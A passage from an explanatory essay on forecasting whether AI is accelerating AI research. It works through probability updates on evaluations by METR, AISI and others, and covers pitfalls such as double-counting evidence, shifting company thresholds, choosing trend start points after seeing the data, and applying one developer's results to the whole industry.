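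Moving the chance of the finding in each range halfway from its old value to 40% gives 50%, 40% and 35%. After the reported doubling, the probabilities are 36%, 39% and 25%. Outsiders ran the test that the agents failed, so that result keeps its full weight, and the final probabilities are 23%, 42% and 35%.

A forecaster should allow for hidden evidence that shows either more or less automation than companies report. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, while Toner and colleagues suggest that companies might release figures selectively to attract investors.

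Such findings would deserve more weight if access improved. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies reveal how they use AI to develop new models. Anthropic also plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If these evaluators separately reached the same conclusion, the forecaster could raise the 50%.

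### Signs of a bad revision

METR's estimate appeared in its own assessment and then in AISI's letter, and the AI Futures Project based its November forecast on it. A forecaster who treated the letter as a second, independent doubling would move from the starting odds to 54%, 32% and 14%, although nobody had measured anything new. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, a forecaster should trace each finding back to the original data before using it.

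Companies can change their thresholds while a forecast is running. Chan, Padarath and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy that compared progress with that of 2018 to 2024, whereas the July 2026 version uses the fastest pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. A forecast about "Anthropic's threshold" should include the wording and date of the version used, so that it isn't later judged against a different one.

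The same problem arises when someone chooses the start of a trend after seeing the data. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, reports two of Anthropic's estimates from the same index. Growth was 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it changed with Opus 4.6.

A forecaster can mistake evidence about one developer for evidence about the whole industry. METR assessed only Anthropic, but ai-monitor's summary gives the twofold estimate in a passage about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a reader could easily apply it to all three. InnovationEval tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster who applied only the agents' failure to OpenAI would get odds of 18%, 42% and 40% for a gap there, compared with 27%, 42% and 31% at Anthropic. The best odds for OpenAI probably lie between these two sets,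 because the companies build their models in similar ways and a real acceleration at one makes acceleration at the other more likely.
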